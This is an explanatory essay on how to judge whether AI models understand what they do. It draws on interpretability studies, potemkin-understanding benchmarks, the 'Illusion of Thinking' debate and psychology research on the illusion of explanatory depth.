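Freeborn found signs of the same structure in his own network. He broke the scores it gave to possible answers into waves of different frequencies. A few frequencies accounted for most of the pattern, as one would expect if the scores depended on the sum of the two numbers. Memorised pairs would need a wide spread of frequencies.

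He gives two reasons why the network moved on from memorising. First, its training included a penalty on large parameter values, which kept favouring simpler solutions even after the network got the training pairs right. Without that penalty, he says, such a network keeps memorising indefinitely. Second, clock arithmetic has a simple rule to find, which is not true of every subject.

Larger models sometimes use similar methods. Queloz and Beckmann describe work by Feucht and colleagues (2026) on Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model from Meta. When someone asks which month is eight months after June, a group of 28 neurons adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The same neurons handle weekdays and hours. However, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3 did arithmetic with rules of thumb, each for a limited range of numbers. So there may be no single answer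 to what a language model has learned, even for addition.

### Freeborn's account

Freeborn uses the clock network to illustrate a general account of understanding. He holds that a system understands a property of something to the extent that it contains an adequate internal model that tracks the property without memorising it, the model has a stable link to the thing, and the system can use the model to make roughly correct predictions. In the clock network, the property is which answer goes with which pair of numbers, the model is the circles, and the link is a fixed code for the input and output numbers.

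The code for interpreting a network's outputs has to be fixed before the test. If a person could decide after each question what the output stood for, she could make any network look right by supplying the correct answers herself.

Freeborn suggests ruling out memorisation by changing things that shouldn't matter and checking whether the predictions stay the same. He also asks whether the model is much more compact than a list of cases. He doesn't require the system to have experiences or put anything into words.

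Freeborn also discusses a network that learned the shape of a doughnut. He gave it 262,144 points in space, each labelled with a number that is negative inside the doughnut, positive outside and zero on the surface. The data included no information labelled as being about holes, but the surface implied by the network's predictions had exactly one. Freeborn counts this as the network understanding that the shape has a hole.

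A dense enough table of points would also contain the hole, so the main evidence that the network learned the rule is its small size, only 4,481 parameters. A separate program, not the network, drew the surface and counted the holes. Freeborn treats the drawing step as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another.

Freeborn also fitted two systems to Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. The first learned curves of the planet's position in the sky over time. It captured regularities such as the planet's periodic backward loops, but did not reveal the shape of the orbit. The second had an elliptical orbit built in and only had to find the right numbers. It put the orbit's eccentricity (how far it departs from a circle) at 0.096 and its period at 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687. Much of the credit belongs to Kepler, who discovered that the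 orbit is elliptical, and Freeborn concedes that it is debatable how far the network itself understands the orbit.

His last case is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of Othello moves without giving it the rules or the board. They then trained a small separate network, called a probe, to read the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity, and it got about 98% of the squares right. This shows only that the activity contains information about the board. To test whether Othello-GPT used that information, they altered the activity so that the probe would read a different board. Othello-GPT's predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on the new board, even when that board could never occur in a real game.

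Li and colleagues' findings seem to conflict with what Vafa and colleagues found about Othello because the two studies tested different things. Li and colleagues tested the next move, which the network had learned to predict, whereas Vafa and colleagues trained their networks on new tasks. In one test, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and checked whether a network treated different sequences of moves alike when they led to the same board. Networks of the type used in language models did no better at this after training on Othello games than networks that started from random parameters (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect). The other four types did better after that training. A network can therefore use a record of the board to choose moves but make little use of it when learning something else.

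### Real but fractured understanding

Freeborn draws on these cases and other people's studies to develop his Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, deep learning systems often acquire real understanding, but as many local rules, each reliable in its own range, instead of a few principles that cover everything. The rules may involve quantities that no scientist would choose, or cues that only work in the training data. A small change to a question can move it from one rule's range into another's, which might explain why a system can do very well on one question and very badly on the next.

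He thinks such patchworks are common because large networks have room for them and training tends to produce them first. Once a patchwork predicts well, further training does little to replace it. The clock network got past this stage because the penalty on large parameters kept changing the network even after it predicted well.

Freeborn's own cases do little to establish the hypothesis, since they are mostly successes. Studies of shortcuts and of arithmetic in language models provide better evidence, and the orbit network also fits the hypothesis. The hypothesis is hard to refute because it is compatible with some networks finding a unified rule. It would be more useful if it predicted which networks will, and the penalty and the simple rule are a start toward such predictions. Freeborn leaves language models for later work, saying we would first have to ask whether they understand language,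 and then whether that gives them any understanding of the world.

### Many mechanisms, one answer

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann object to the word "fractured" because it suggests that something whole has broken. They compare a language model to a jury whose members are replaced every morning. Each group reads the notes on the table and adds its own, and the last group announces the verdict. Some jurors are experts, others judge witnesses by their manner, and nobody is in charge. Each group represents a layer of the network, and the notes represent the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Queloz and Beckmann call this arrangement polyphonic, meaning many-voiced.

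If they are right, finding a crude rule of thumb inside a model doesn't show that the model lacks understanding. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, gets the exact answer to 36 + 59 by combining a rough estimate with the last digit of the sum.

We can't conclude much from finding that a known mechanism is inactive, because another may be doing the same job. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports twenty searches of the language model GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could do a task on its own. The searches found several such sets with little overlap.

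A model can also contain reliable mechanisms for a task and still make mistakes because unreliable ones outweigh them. Rai and colleagues (2025) found this in language models that made errors in closing brackets. Strengthening the reliable mechanisms could raise accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

Queloz and Beckmann ask whether a model contains a sound mechanism for the task, meaning one that matches the relevant structure of the subject closely enough to give reliable answers. They also ask whether the question activates that mechanism, whether the model applies it correctly, and whether it controls the answer. A model might have a very accurate and general mechanism that rarely determines its answers. In their terms, its understanding is deep but has a weak hold on what it does.

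An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) illustrates the case where a system has learned the underlying rule. The researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The description hadn't named the disease, but the symptoms activated a pattern in the network that represents it, which in turn activated patterns for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia pattern, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would fit a problem with the bile ducts.

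The taxi network may have a sound mechanism that it misapplies. Queloz and Beckmann, in a forthcoming study with Freitas, report finding an accurate map of Manhattan in the network's internal activity. They attribute the trouble to keeping track of the taxi's position on that map. On very long trips, or after many detours, the signal for the taxi's position becomes too weak, and the network may choose a turn that would be legal only at some other intersection.

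If this holds up, Vafa and colleagues were wrong to conclude that the network was far from recovering the street map. But the new study seems to concern the network trained on random wanderings, since it discusses what happens when three quarters of the turns are detours, and the shortest-route network failed with far fewer. On the functional view, the detour failures count against the network either way, because a passenger gains nothing from a map the network can't use. The finding would matter more to an engineer, who would know to repair the tracking rather than the map.

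### Whether we can do without the idea of understanding

Some critics, whom Queloz and Beckmann call deflationists, say we should describe language models only in mathematical or statistical terms. A model multiplies matrices and matches patterns, and on this view there is nothing more to say about whether it understands.

Queloz and Beckmann reply with what they call the reintroduction argument. They accept the mathematical description but point out that it applies equally to an accurate diagnosis and an absurd one. The doctor with the perplexing patient has to tell these apart. Even if she speaks only of pattern-matching, she must separate the kind that follows the causes of a disease from the kind that follows the wording of the question. She might ask whether the diagnosis would change if a cause were different, whether it would stay the same if irrelevant details changed, and whether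 it fits the model's other answers. Philosophers use much the same questions to say what understanding is, so she has reintroduced the concept without using the word. This fits their proxy argument, which holds that we have the concept of understanding in order to find competence we can rely on.

A deflationist can accept most of this and still refuse to say that the model understands. A pocket calculator contains a sound mechanism for addition, which every sum activates and which controls the display. We trust the calculator because of this mechanism, and we can explain that trust without saying that the calculator understands addition. Queloz and Beckmann could answer that we don't need a richer vocabulary for a calculator because it does one narrow job, but that a language model has many mechanisms of uneven quality, so we need some way to say which kind produced an answer.

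The argument shows that "it's only statistics" is not enough to determine how far to trust an output. A deflationist can accept that good and bad mechanisms differ without calling the difference "understanding". If she does, the remaining dispute is largely about a word, unless she thinks understanding also requires something a sound mechanism can't supply, such as conscious experience.

### How far inspection reaches in the largest models

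Most of this evidence comes from networks much smaller than frontier models, the most capable systems of the day. Queloz and Beckmann accept that frontier models are too complex to reverse-engineer in full, but argue that we often don't need to, because examining how a model does one type of task may be enough. The smaller networks also show that this kind of architecture can develop sound mechanisms. Size may even help, for example by leaving room for mechanisms for rare tasks that a smaller network would neglect. But they acknowledge that being better able to form such a mechanism doesn't mean that a model has formed it or relies on it.

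The methods have limits too. To trace the preeclampsia answer, the researchers trained a second network, built from parts that are easier to interpret, to imitate the model, then mapped which parts activated which. The full map has millions of links, so they kept only those that account for most of the computation. Whatever the second network fails to reproduce appears on the map as unexplained error. The result covers one answer to one question, which may justify some trust in similar diagnoses but not in the model's medical knowledge as a whole. Several mechanisms can do the same job, so watching a known one won't always reveal what produced the next answer.

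Developers increasingly include some evidence of this kind in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Queloz and Beckmann hope that system cards will eventually certify that sound mechanisms govern a model's answers on particular tasks. People who cannot look inside a model still have to rely on tests of its behaviour under changed conditions. Queloz and Beckmann regard the results as a hint about what is inside, not as conclusive evidence.

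## What failures show about understanding

A haiku, as schools usually teach it, has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose a student claims to understand haikus, but the middle line of her first one has eight syllables. She says she was experimenting. Her second has four lines, and she says the subject needed an extra one. If her teacher always accepts excuses like these, every poem passes. A pass is then certain whether or not she understands haikus, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds that she does.

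On the functional view, understanding should be tested with trials that a learner could visibly fail. The same standard applies to a critic who attributes every correct answer to memorisation and treats every wrong one as proof that a system understands nothing. Whether the claim is that a system understands or that it doesn't, testing it requires someone to say beforehand which results would count against it.

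### Wrong rules, erratic answers and unnoticed errors

People tend to misunderstand concepts in systematic ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables. All her haikus will contain the same mistake, so a teacher who has seen three can predict the mistake in the fourth and correct it with one sentence. Her errors are evidence that she has learned a rule and that most of it is right.

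Another student writes middle lines of six, nine and seven syllables. No rule predicts these, and telling him the right number may not help, because he might already know it but be unable to count syllables. His one correct line, the one with seven syllables, is weak evidence that he can write haikus. The teacher could not have distinguished the two students by reading one poem from each, so she has to set the same kind of task several times.

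A reader checking a haiku has to count its syllables. Someone who simply enjoys a haiku about frost may never notice that the middle line is too long. Language models' errors are especially easy to miss because their wrong answers are usually as fluent as their right ones.

### Potemkin understanding

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but failed to produce rhyming words when asked to use the scheme. When asked about the result, it correctly answered that the words did not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were supposedly all façade. A model shows potemkin understanding if it correctly answers the questions that would show understanding in a person but misapplies the same concept elsewhere.

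They make the idea precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function f: X → {0, 1}, where X is the set of relevant texts and f marks each one as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have, and F_l is the set that language models might have.

A keystone for a concept is a minimal set of questions that only a person who interprets the concept correctly could get entirely right. Keystones can be short because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Suppose the only mistake people make about haikus is to expect lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and that some model accepts any three lines.

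| Syllables in the poem | Correct rule | Person who expects 5-8-5 | Model that accepts any three lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku |
| 5-8-5 | Not a haiku | Haiku | Haiku |
| 4-4-4 | Not a haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku |

For people, the first poem is a keystone by itself, because anyone who calls it a haiku must have the correct rule. The model also calls it a haiku but gets the other two poems wrong. A model has potemkin understanding if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in a keystone but f ≠ f\*. Each x it gets wrong is a potemkin.

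Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam built from keystones is a fair test of a model if F_l, the set of ways the model can misunderstand a concept, equals F_h, the set of ways people can. It would be enough for every misunderstanding in F_l to be in F_h as well. A high score on the bar exam can mean less for a model than for a law graduate because the model may misunderstand the law in ways that people don't, and the exam may not detect them.

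### Defining a concept and using it

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as analogy, 9 ideas from game theory such as the zero-sum game, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy (continuing something because of what one has already spent on it). The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then measured how often the models made mistakes when using the concepts they had defined correctly.

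| Task | Example | Potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generate | Write an analogy about friendship that includes a given word | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Fill in the missing part of a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the first error rate to make 1 correspond to guessing, because someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 28% of answers were wrong. The other two rates are not doubled.

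Failure rates also varied widely between subjects. Averaged over the seven models, about 71% of the generated game theory examples were wrong, compared with 40% for literary techniques and 16% for psychological biases. The game theory tasks were demanding. One required a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes in which no player could do better without another doing worse, and could also forbid repeated numbers. A person who understands Pareto optimality might still get that wrong. In the classification of biases, by contrast, the examples were posts from a Reddit forum and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists, so some of the labels are probably debatable.

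The most detailed public criticism of the study is a post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*. It objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this objection with a further analysis that required some correct classifications as well as the definition. Results on later questions improved only modestly.

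The post's other main objection is harder to answer. The researchers did not measure how often people who can define these concepts misapply them. They show examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood would make, but they selected those examples. The post's writer suspects that the rate for people would be below 20% to 30%, and accepts that the study is some evidence that models generalise badly. (The post also divides all three potemkin rates by two to undo the doubling, which makes the errors in generating and editing look half as common as they were.)

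### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misapplies a concept may have a consistent but wrong idea of it, like the person who expects 5-8-5, or it may have no consistent idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own text and asked whether the text was an example of the concept.

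The score is twice the rate at which a model's answers contradict each other, so 1 means guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.64, so its answers contradicted each other about 32% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03, or about 1.5%. In game theory, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, slightly worse than guessing.

The researchers conclude that the models' failures come from incoherence as well as from wrong ideas. That fits GPT-4o much better than DeepSeek-R1, which was inconsistent about its own examples only about 2% of the time but misclassified about 24% of the researchers' examples. Many of DeepSeek-R1's errors may come from a stable wrong rule, or from labels that are open to reasonable disagreement. The comparison is rough, because the examples a model writes may be easier than the researchers' examples.

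A self-consistent model can still be wrong. A student who thinks haiku follow a 5-8-5 syllable pattern would write one with eight syllables in the middle line and approve it the next day. Inconsistency is more informative, since at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong. It is also a problem for the formal definition of potemkin understanding, which assigns each model a single interpretation f. If a model's answer changes from one attempt to the next, it has no single f to compare with the correct interpretation, f\*. If models use many mechanisms, as Queloz and Beckmann describe, one might supply the definition and a less reliable one might handle the example.

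### Whether the automated rate is a lower bound

Mancoridis and colleagues also devised a test that needs no human markers. When a model correctly answered a question from a large set of exam questions, they had it write and answer five related questions, then produce a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then graded all the answers, and the researchers counted a potemkin whenever it marked an original answer wrong or an altered one right. The potemkin rate they report is double the share of such verdicts, so the average rate of 0.62 means that about 31% of verdicts were unexpected.

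The paper calls this rate a lower bound, meaning that the true rate can only be higher. The test counts a mistake whenever the model rejects its own answer, because either the answer or the rejection must be wrong. It misses the mistake when the model gives a wrong answer and then accepts it.

The test works only if we care equally about mistakes in answering and in grading, and if every such mistake shows a misunderstanding of the concept. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly and then wrongly rejects 30 of them when grading its own answers. The test counts 30 potemkins, although someone who used the model only to answer questions would see no errors.

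The study's example seems to be a case like this. A model wrote a question about two people at a family reunion, where one person's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. It answered that the two people are third cousins, and then did not agree with that answer. The answer was correct, because the father and mother are second cousins, which makes the two people third cousins.

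The instructions also told the model to accept an answer only if all of its reasoning was correct, so a strict grader might reject a right answer over a small flaw in its explanation. A lenient grader that approved everything would miss all the planted errors and score 1. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came close, at 0.86. People who understand a subject also miss subtle errors, so such misses may be failures of proofreading. The figure of 0.62 is better evidence that models were unreliable at checking their own work than that they misunderstood most concepts.

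All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a replication on newer ones, so the numbers shouldn't be used to describe current models. Anyone can still apply the method to a new model by asking it to define a concept and then checking whether it can use that concept.

### Good actions with bad explanations, and the reverse

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) studied explanation and action together by giving a language model technical problems to work on over ten rounds. In each round, the model saw measurements, stated a hypothesis about the cause of the problem, chose a change, and saw the result. The main model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the experiments ran from December 2025 to January 2026.

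One task was to make small programs run faster by changing how a compiler translates them into instructions for the processor. The model received only indirect signs of what the processor was doing, such as how often it failed to find data in its fast memory. The other task was to improve the training of a small neural network that classifies pictures. For this task, the model had access to the network's errors and to how sharply its parameters were changing.

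| Task | Changes that improved the result | Hypotheses that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training a neural network | 60% | 90% |

In one program, the model proposed a change to reduce failed memory lookups. The program ran at most 1.3% faster, but the rate of failed lookups stayed at about 22.2%, so the speed-up must have had another cause. In the training task, the model correctly identified a new training method as the cause of unstable learning. Its remedy was to cap the size of the parameter changes, but the network's error on unseen pictures rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

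Chacón Sartori points out that the model's reasoning was coherent in both cases, so a reader could not have told from the text which part had gone wrong. Nobody notices such fluent errors unless someone measures the result. He concludes that a system understands only if its explanations are correct, its actions succeed, and the actions result from the explanations.

The exact percentages are less convincing. A change with no effect will appear to speed up a program about half the time, and the gains here could be tiny. An appendix gives average success rates of only 33% and 20% for runs in which the model saw its last five or ten attempts, far below the headline 72%. Chacón Sartori also says that his measure of explanations could be off by 10 to 15 points, partly because a correct hypothesis can concern something that the measurements don't pick up. He claims only that success and correct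 explanation can each sometimes occur without the other. The study can show that, but with only two tasks it can't show how often it happens.

The training result also has a human parallel. A doctor may correctly diagnose a disease that she can't treat, and we wouldn't say she had misunderstood the disease. Chacón Sartori answers that a good doctor knows when she can't treat something and refers the patient, whereas the model prescribed with the same confidence whether or not it could treat the problem.

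### Failing despite having the ability

A student who knows the material may fail an exam because she is nervous. Psychologists call this a failure of performance rather than competence. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers should allow for the same possibility in models. By competence they mean what a system could do under ideal conditions. They think researchers readily point out that a model can succeed without competence but seldom consider that it might fail despite having it.

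They call the mistake of ignoring this second possibility auxiliary oversight. One common cause is that a test also requires some other ability. For example, to find out whether a model has learned English grammar, a researcher could show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better, or she could check which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. Hu and Frank (2024) found that the second method often gives better results. The model may follow the rule whenever it writes but be bad at answering questions about grammar. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model can't answer in the format a test requires but the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may reveal the relevant ability.

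A failure can also result from too little computation. A person who can't multiply two large numbers in her head may succeed at once with pen and paper. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that can repeat its internal calculations a variable number of times before answering. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars but had to get larger jars because something was too big. With the same parameters, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big after few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

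Interference inside a network can also cause failures, as with the errors in closing brackets. A network trained on clock arithmetic can fail on new sums even after it has learned the general method, because the answers it memorised earlier still interfere with its output.

Comparisons with people can also go wrong simply because the people were better prepared for the test. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than language models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When Lampinen (2023) gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

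*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a double standard that worsens comparisons between people and language models. Researchers may dismiss people's grammatical mistakes as slips but expect a model to be almost perfect before crediting it with the same competence. A tester who excuses people's slips may need to excuse some of the model's errors too, and one who counts slips as failures should compare the model with how people actually perform.

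Millière and Rathkopf describe another bias, mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever its method differs from ours. They argue that a general method for adding numbers is a competence at addition, even if no human would use it. Someone could object that people are the only undisputed example of thinking in language, so we have no other standard. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point for the search, but not as a requirement for every system.

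A defender of the model could appeal to competence under "ideal conditions" to excuse any failure, blaming the format, the time allowed or some hidden interference. The defender would then be in the same position as the student with her experimental haikus. Millière and Rathkopf offer a partial safeguard. A demand counts as an excuse only if it makes performance worse and is independent of the ability the test is meant to measure.

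Some failures are easy to classify. Avoiding repeated numbers in a table of payoffs has nothing to do with Pareto optimality, so a model that fails only on that condition may understand the concept. But counting syllables is part of applying the concept of a haiku, so a model that can't count them can't fully apply the concept.

Other cases are disputed. In one letter puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, so MNO should become MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that models did worse when the letters followed an invented alphabetical order, and took this as evidence that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the changed puzzle requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. Counting is a different skill from seeing an analogy, but someone who understands "two letters later" should be able to find that letter in any alphabet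 she can look at.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument of this kind began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). It tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made gradually harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

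Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on those of medium difficulty, and both kinds solved none of the hardest. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed completely, these models also began to write less reasoning, although they were far below the limit of 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues also report that giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help, and conclude that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

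In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests and pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs made up of a person and their agent cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), N pairs can cross in a boat that holds k people if and only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. A boat that holds three people therefore allows at most five pairs. The Apple study, as first published, included puzzles with six or more pairs and scored every attempt at them as a failure.

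That objection is decisive for those puzzles but doesn't apply to the other three kinds. For the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen argued that models ran out of room to write their answers. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000, which is over the limit. But most models failed before nine disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models chose to stop early, quoting one that wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

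Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials to be sure. This suggests that the models knew the method and failed only at writing out thousands of moves. But textbooks have used the Tower of Hanoi to teach programming for decades, so a model could reproduce the program from memory, much as it could recite the definition of a haiku.

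The collapse is hard to interpret because scores could seem to collapse even if the model's grasp of the rule stayed the same. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, never notices its mistakes, and fails if a single move is wrong. It would solve about 73% of five-disk puzzles (31 moves), 28% of seven-disk puzzles (127 moves), 8% of eight-disk puzzles (255 moves) and fewer than 1% of nine-disk puzzles (511 moves).

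The best argument for Apple's reading is that a person who understood the rule could get through 255 moves with pencil and paper by checking the position as she went. The models had plenty of tokens left for such checks, yet they used fewer tokens as the puzzles got harder. The best argument for Lawsen's reading is that finding a method and carrying it out hundreds of times are different abilities. Giving the models an explicit algorithm didn't help, which suggests that their main problem wasn't finding the method. I think the study shows that these models, which date from 2025 or slightly earlier, couldn't carry out a long procedure reliably. Neither the study nor Lawsen's program test shows whether they understood the procedure.

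### Checks that separate the two readings

Before attributing a failure to the model, a tester should confirm that the task has a solution and that the answer fits within the output limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only the Tower of Hanoi, which is always solvable, with at most eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens. Lawsen's two main complaints about the Apple study, that it included impossible puzzles and left too little room for the answer, would therefore not apply to a failure in this one.

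The tester can then check where the first mistake occurs. A model that slips on 1% of moves would typically get about 70 moves into a long solution before its first mistake. If it solves five-disk puzzles but goes wrong within the first ten moves of almost every eight-disk puzzle, occasional slips are a poor explanation. The tester can also repeat a puzzle to see whether the model makes the same wrong move each time, which would suggest that it is following a wrong rule.

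It also helps to ask for the same knowledge in another form. The tester could show the model many legal positions from the middle of a ten-disk puzzle and ask only for the next move of a shortest solution, instead of a full solution or a textbook program. Each answer is a few tokens long, a computer can check it, and a memorised list of moves from the full stack would be little use. A model that does well on this test but fails to write out all 1,023 moves has a problem with long execution. If it does badly on both, it probably lacks the rule, unless it has misread the positions. The tester can check for misreading by asking which disk is on top of each peg.

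When the tester suspects some other obstacle, she should remove only that one and see whether the score recovers. She can offer worked examples, more time to reason or an easier answer format, as long as people in the comparison get the same help and it doesn't contain the missing knowledge. To check for this, she can give the same help with a concept the model is known to lack. If the score rises just as much, the help is supplying the answer.

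Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct check is to look inside the model for a mechanism that could do the task and for whatever is blocking that mechanism. If nobody can do that, a defender of the model should at least name the obstacle before the next test and predict how much the score will rise without it. If the score doesn't rise, the failure counts against the model.

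## The feeling of understanding in people

People usually judge whether they understand something by how clear it seems to them, and they rarely test themselves. In *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Waytz (2017) imagines asking a hundred people on the street whether they understand how a refrigerator works. He thinks most would say yes, but would fall silent or stammer if asked for the exact steps. Psychologists have been running experiments much like this since 2002.

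### What the feeling does for us

The feeling of understanding is a form of metacognition, which is a person's awareness of their own knowledge and thinking. Another example is the feeling that you know an actor's name even though you can't recall it yet.

Drawing on the psychologist Frank Keil, Ylikoski describes two uses of the feeling of understanding. It gives people the confidence to try something, and it helps them judge when they know enough to stop searching. A woman with a dripping tap may watch repair videos until the job makes sense to her, and then try it herself. If it never makes sense, she calls a plumber. Learning everything about taps would take longer than the repair is worth, so she needs a signal to stop, even if it is sometimes wrong. Ylikoski adds that satisfying curiosity is rewarding, which gives people a reason to go on learning.

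The feeling of understanding can be wrong in two ways. Someone learning from videos how a tap works may understand it without feeling that she does, so she watches another video and loses ten minutes. Feeling that she understands it when she doesn't is usually worse, because she stops looking and never reaches the video that would have corrected her.

The feeling also tends to come all at once ("now I get it!"), while understanding comes in degrees and always concerns a particular aspect of a thing. The woman may understand how to shut off the water but feel that she understands the whole tap.

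### Rozenblit and Keil's experiments

In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overrate how well they can explain how things work, which becomes apparent when they try. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they first taught participants to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then asked them to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* describes a 1 as little more than a vague image and a 7 as a perfectly detailed mental blueprint.

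Participants went through three further stages for four of the 48 items. After each stage, they re-rated their initial understanding of the item. An item might be, for example, a cylinder lock, the kind in most front doors.

| Stage | What the participant did | With a cylinder lock |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Wrote out the mechanism, with each step causing the next | How does turning the key move the bolt? |
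| Diagnostic question | Answered a question that requires knowing the mechanism | How would you pick the lock? |
| Expert account | Read a short but thorough explanation | The key lifts a row of pins to the right heights, which frees the cylinder to turn |

The expert account couldn't raise a rating just by teaching the participant something, because every rating was about what she had known before.

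The first study had only 16 participants, all students at Yale. Later studies had more, and one used students from a less selective university. Ylikoski reports that ratings dropped sharply across the studies and that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance.

Later experiments with many more people found the same drop. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated how well they understood six devices, without any training on the scale, then explained one device and rated all six again. Ratings of the explained device fell by an average of about 0.3 standard deviations of the individual changes, calculated from the paper's test statistic. A fall that large is very unlikely to be due to chance in a sample this size, but many people's ratings could still have stayed the same or risen.

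Studies of political policies have found similar results. *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013) reported that people who tried to explain a policy in detail then rated their understanding of it lower and took more moderate positions. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated two of those experiments with samples of 306, 405 and 343. Participants again reported less understanding after explaining, but none of the key effects on extremism and partisanship was statistically significant. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* also found the drop in self-rated understanding, in a much larger sample than earlier studies. So the drop seems reliable, but we can't assume that people who notice their ignorance also change their other views.

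### Facts, recipes and film plots

Rozenblit and Keil also asked people about other kinds of knowledge, such as the names of capital cities, the plots of films and how to cook pasta. People overestimated their knowledge less on these topics than on mechanisms. Ylikoski describes people's ratings of their own knowledge of facts, procedures and narratives as quite well calibrated.

The illusion seems to be specific to explanations. If people became more modest after any test, or always rated themselves too highly at first, their ratings for capital cities should have fallen as much as their ratings for locks, but they did not.

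Ylikoski passes on four causes that Rozenblit and Keil suggested.

One reason people overestimate their understanding is that they confuse what they remember with what they can see. Someone standing next to a bicycle can see how the pedals turn the back wheel by following the chain. She may think she remembers this connection when she is only looking at it, and be unable to explain it once the bicycle is gone.

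People can also confuse levels of explanation. A driver knows that the brakes stop the car, and perhaps that pads press on a disc. This knowledge is real, but it also gives her the sense that she understands the deeper mechanism, such as how a light push of her foot produces so much force at the wheels.

Third, people can't easily tell whether their own explanation is complete. The question "What is the capital of Peru?" has a one-word answer, so a person can tell at once whether she has it. But when she asks herself how a refrigerator works, she doesn't know what a complete answer would include.

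The last cause is lack of practice. Most of us have tried to recall names thousands of times and know how often we fail. We seldom explain a mechanism from beginning to end, so we don't know how often we would fail at it.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that ordinary language adds to the confusion. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair her phone with a speaker wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. When a psychologist asks how well she understands the speaker, she may answer the easier question of how well she can use it. If so, part of the illusion comes from misunderstanding the question, and her rating might accurately reflect how well she can use the speaker.

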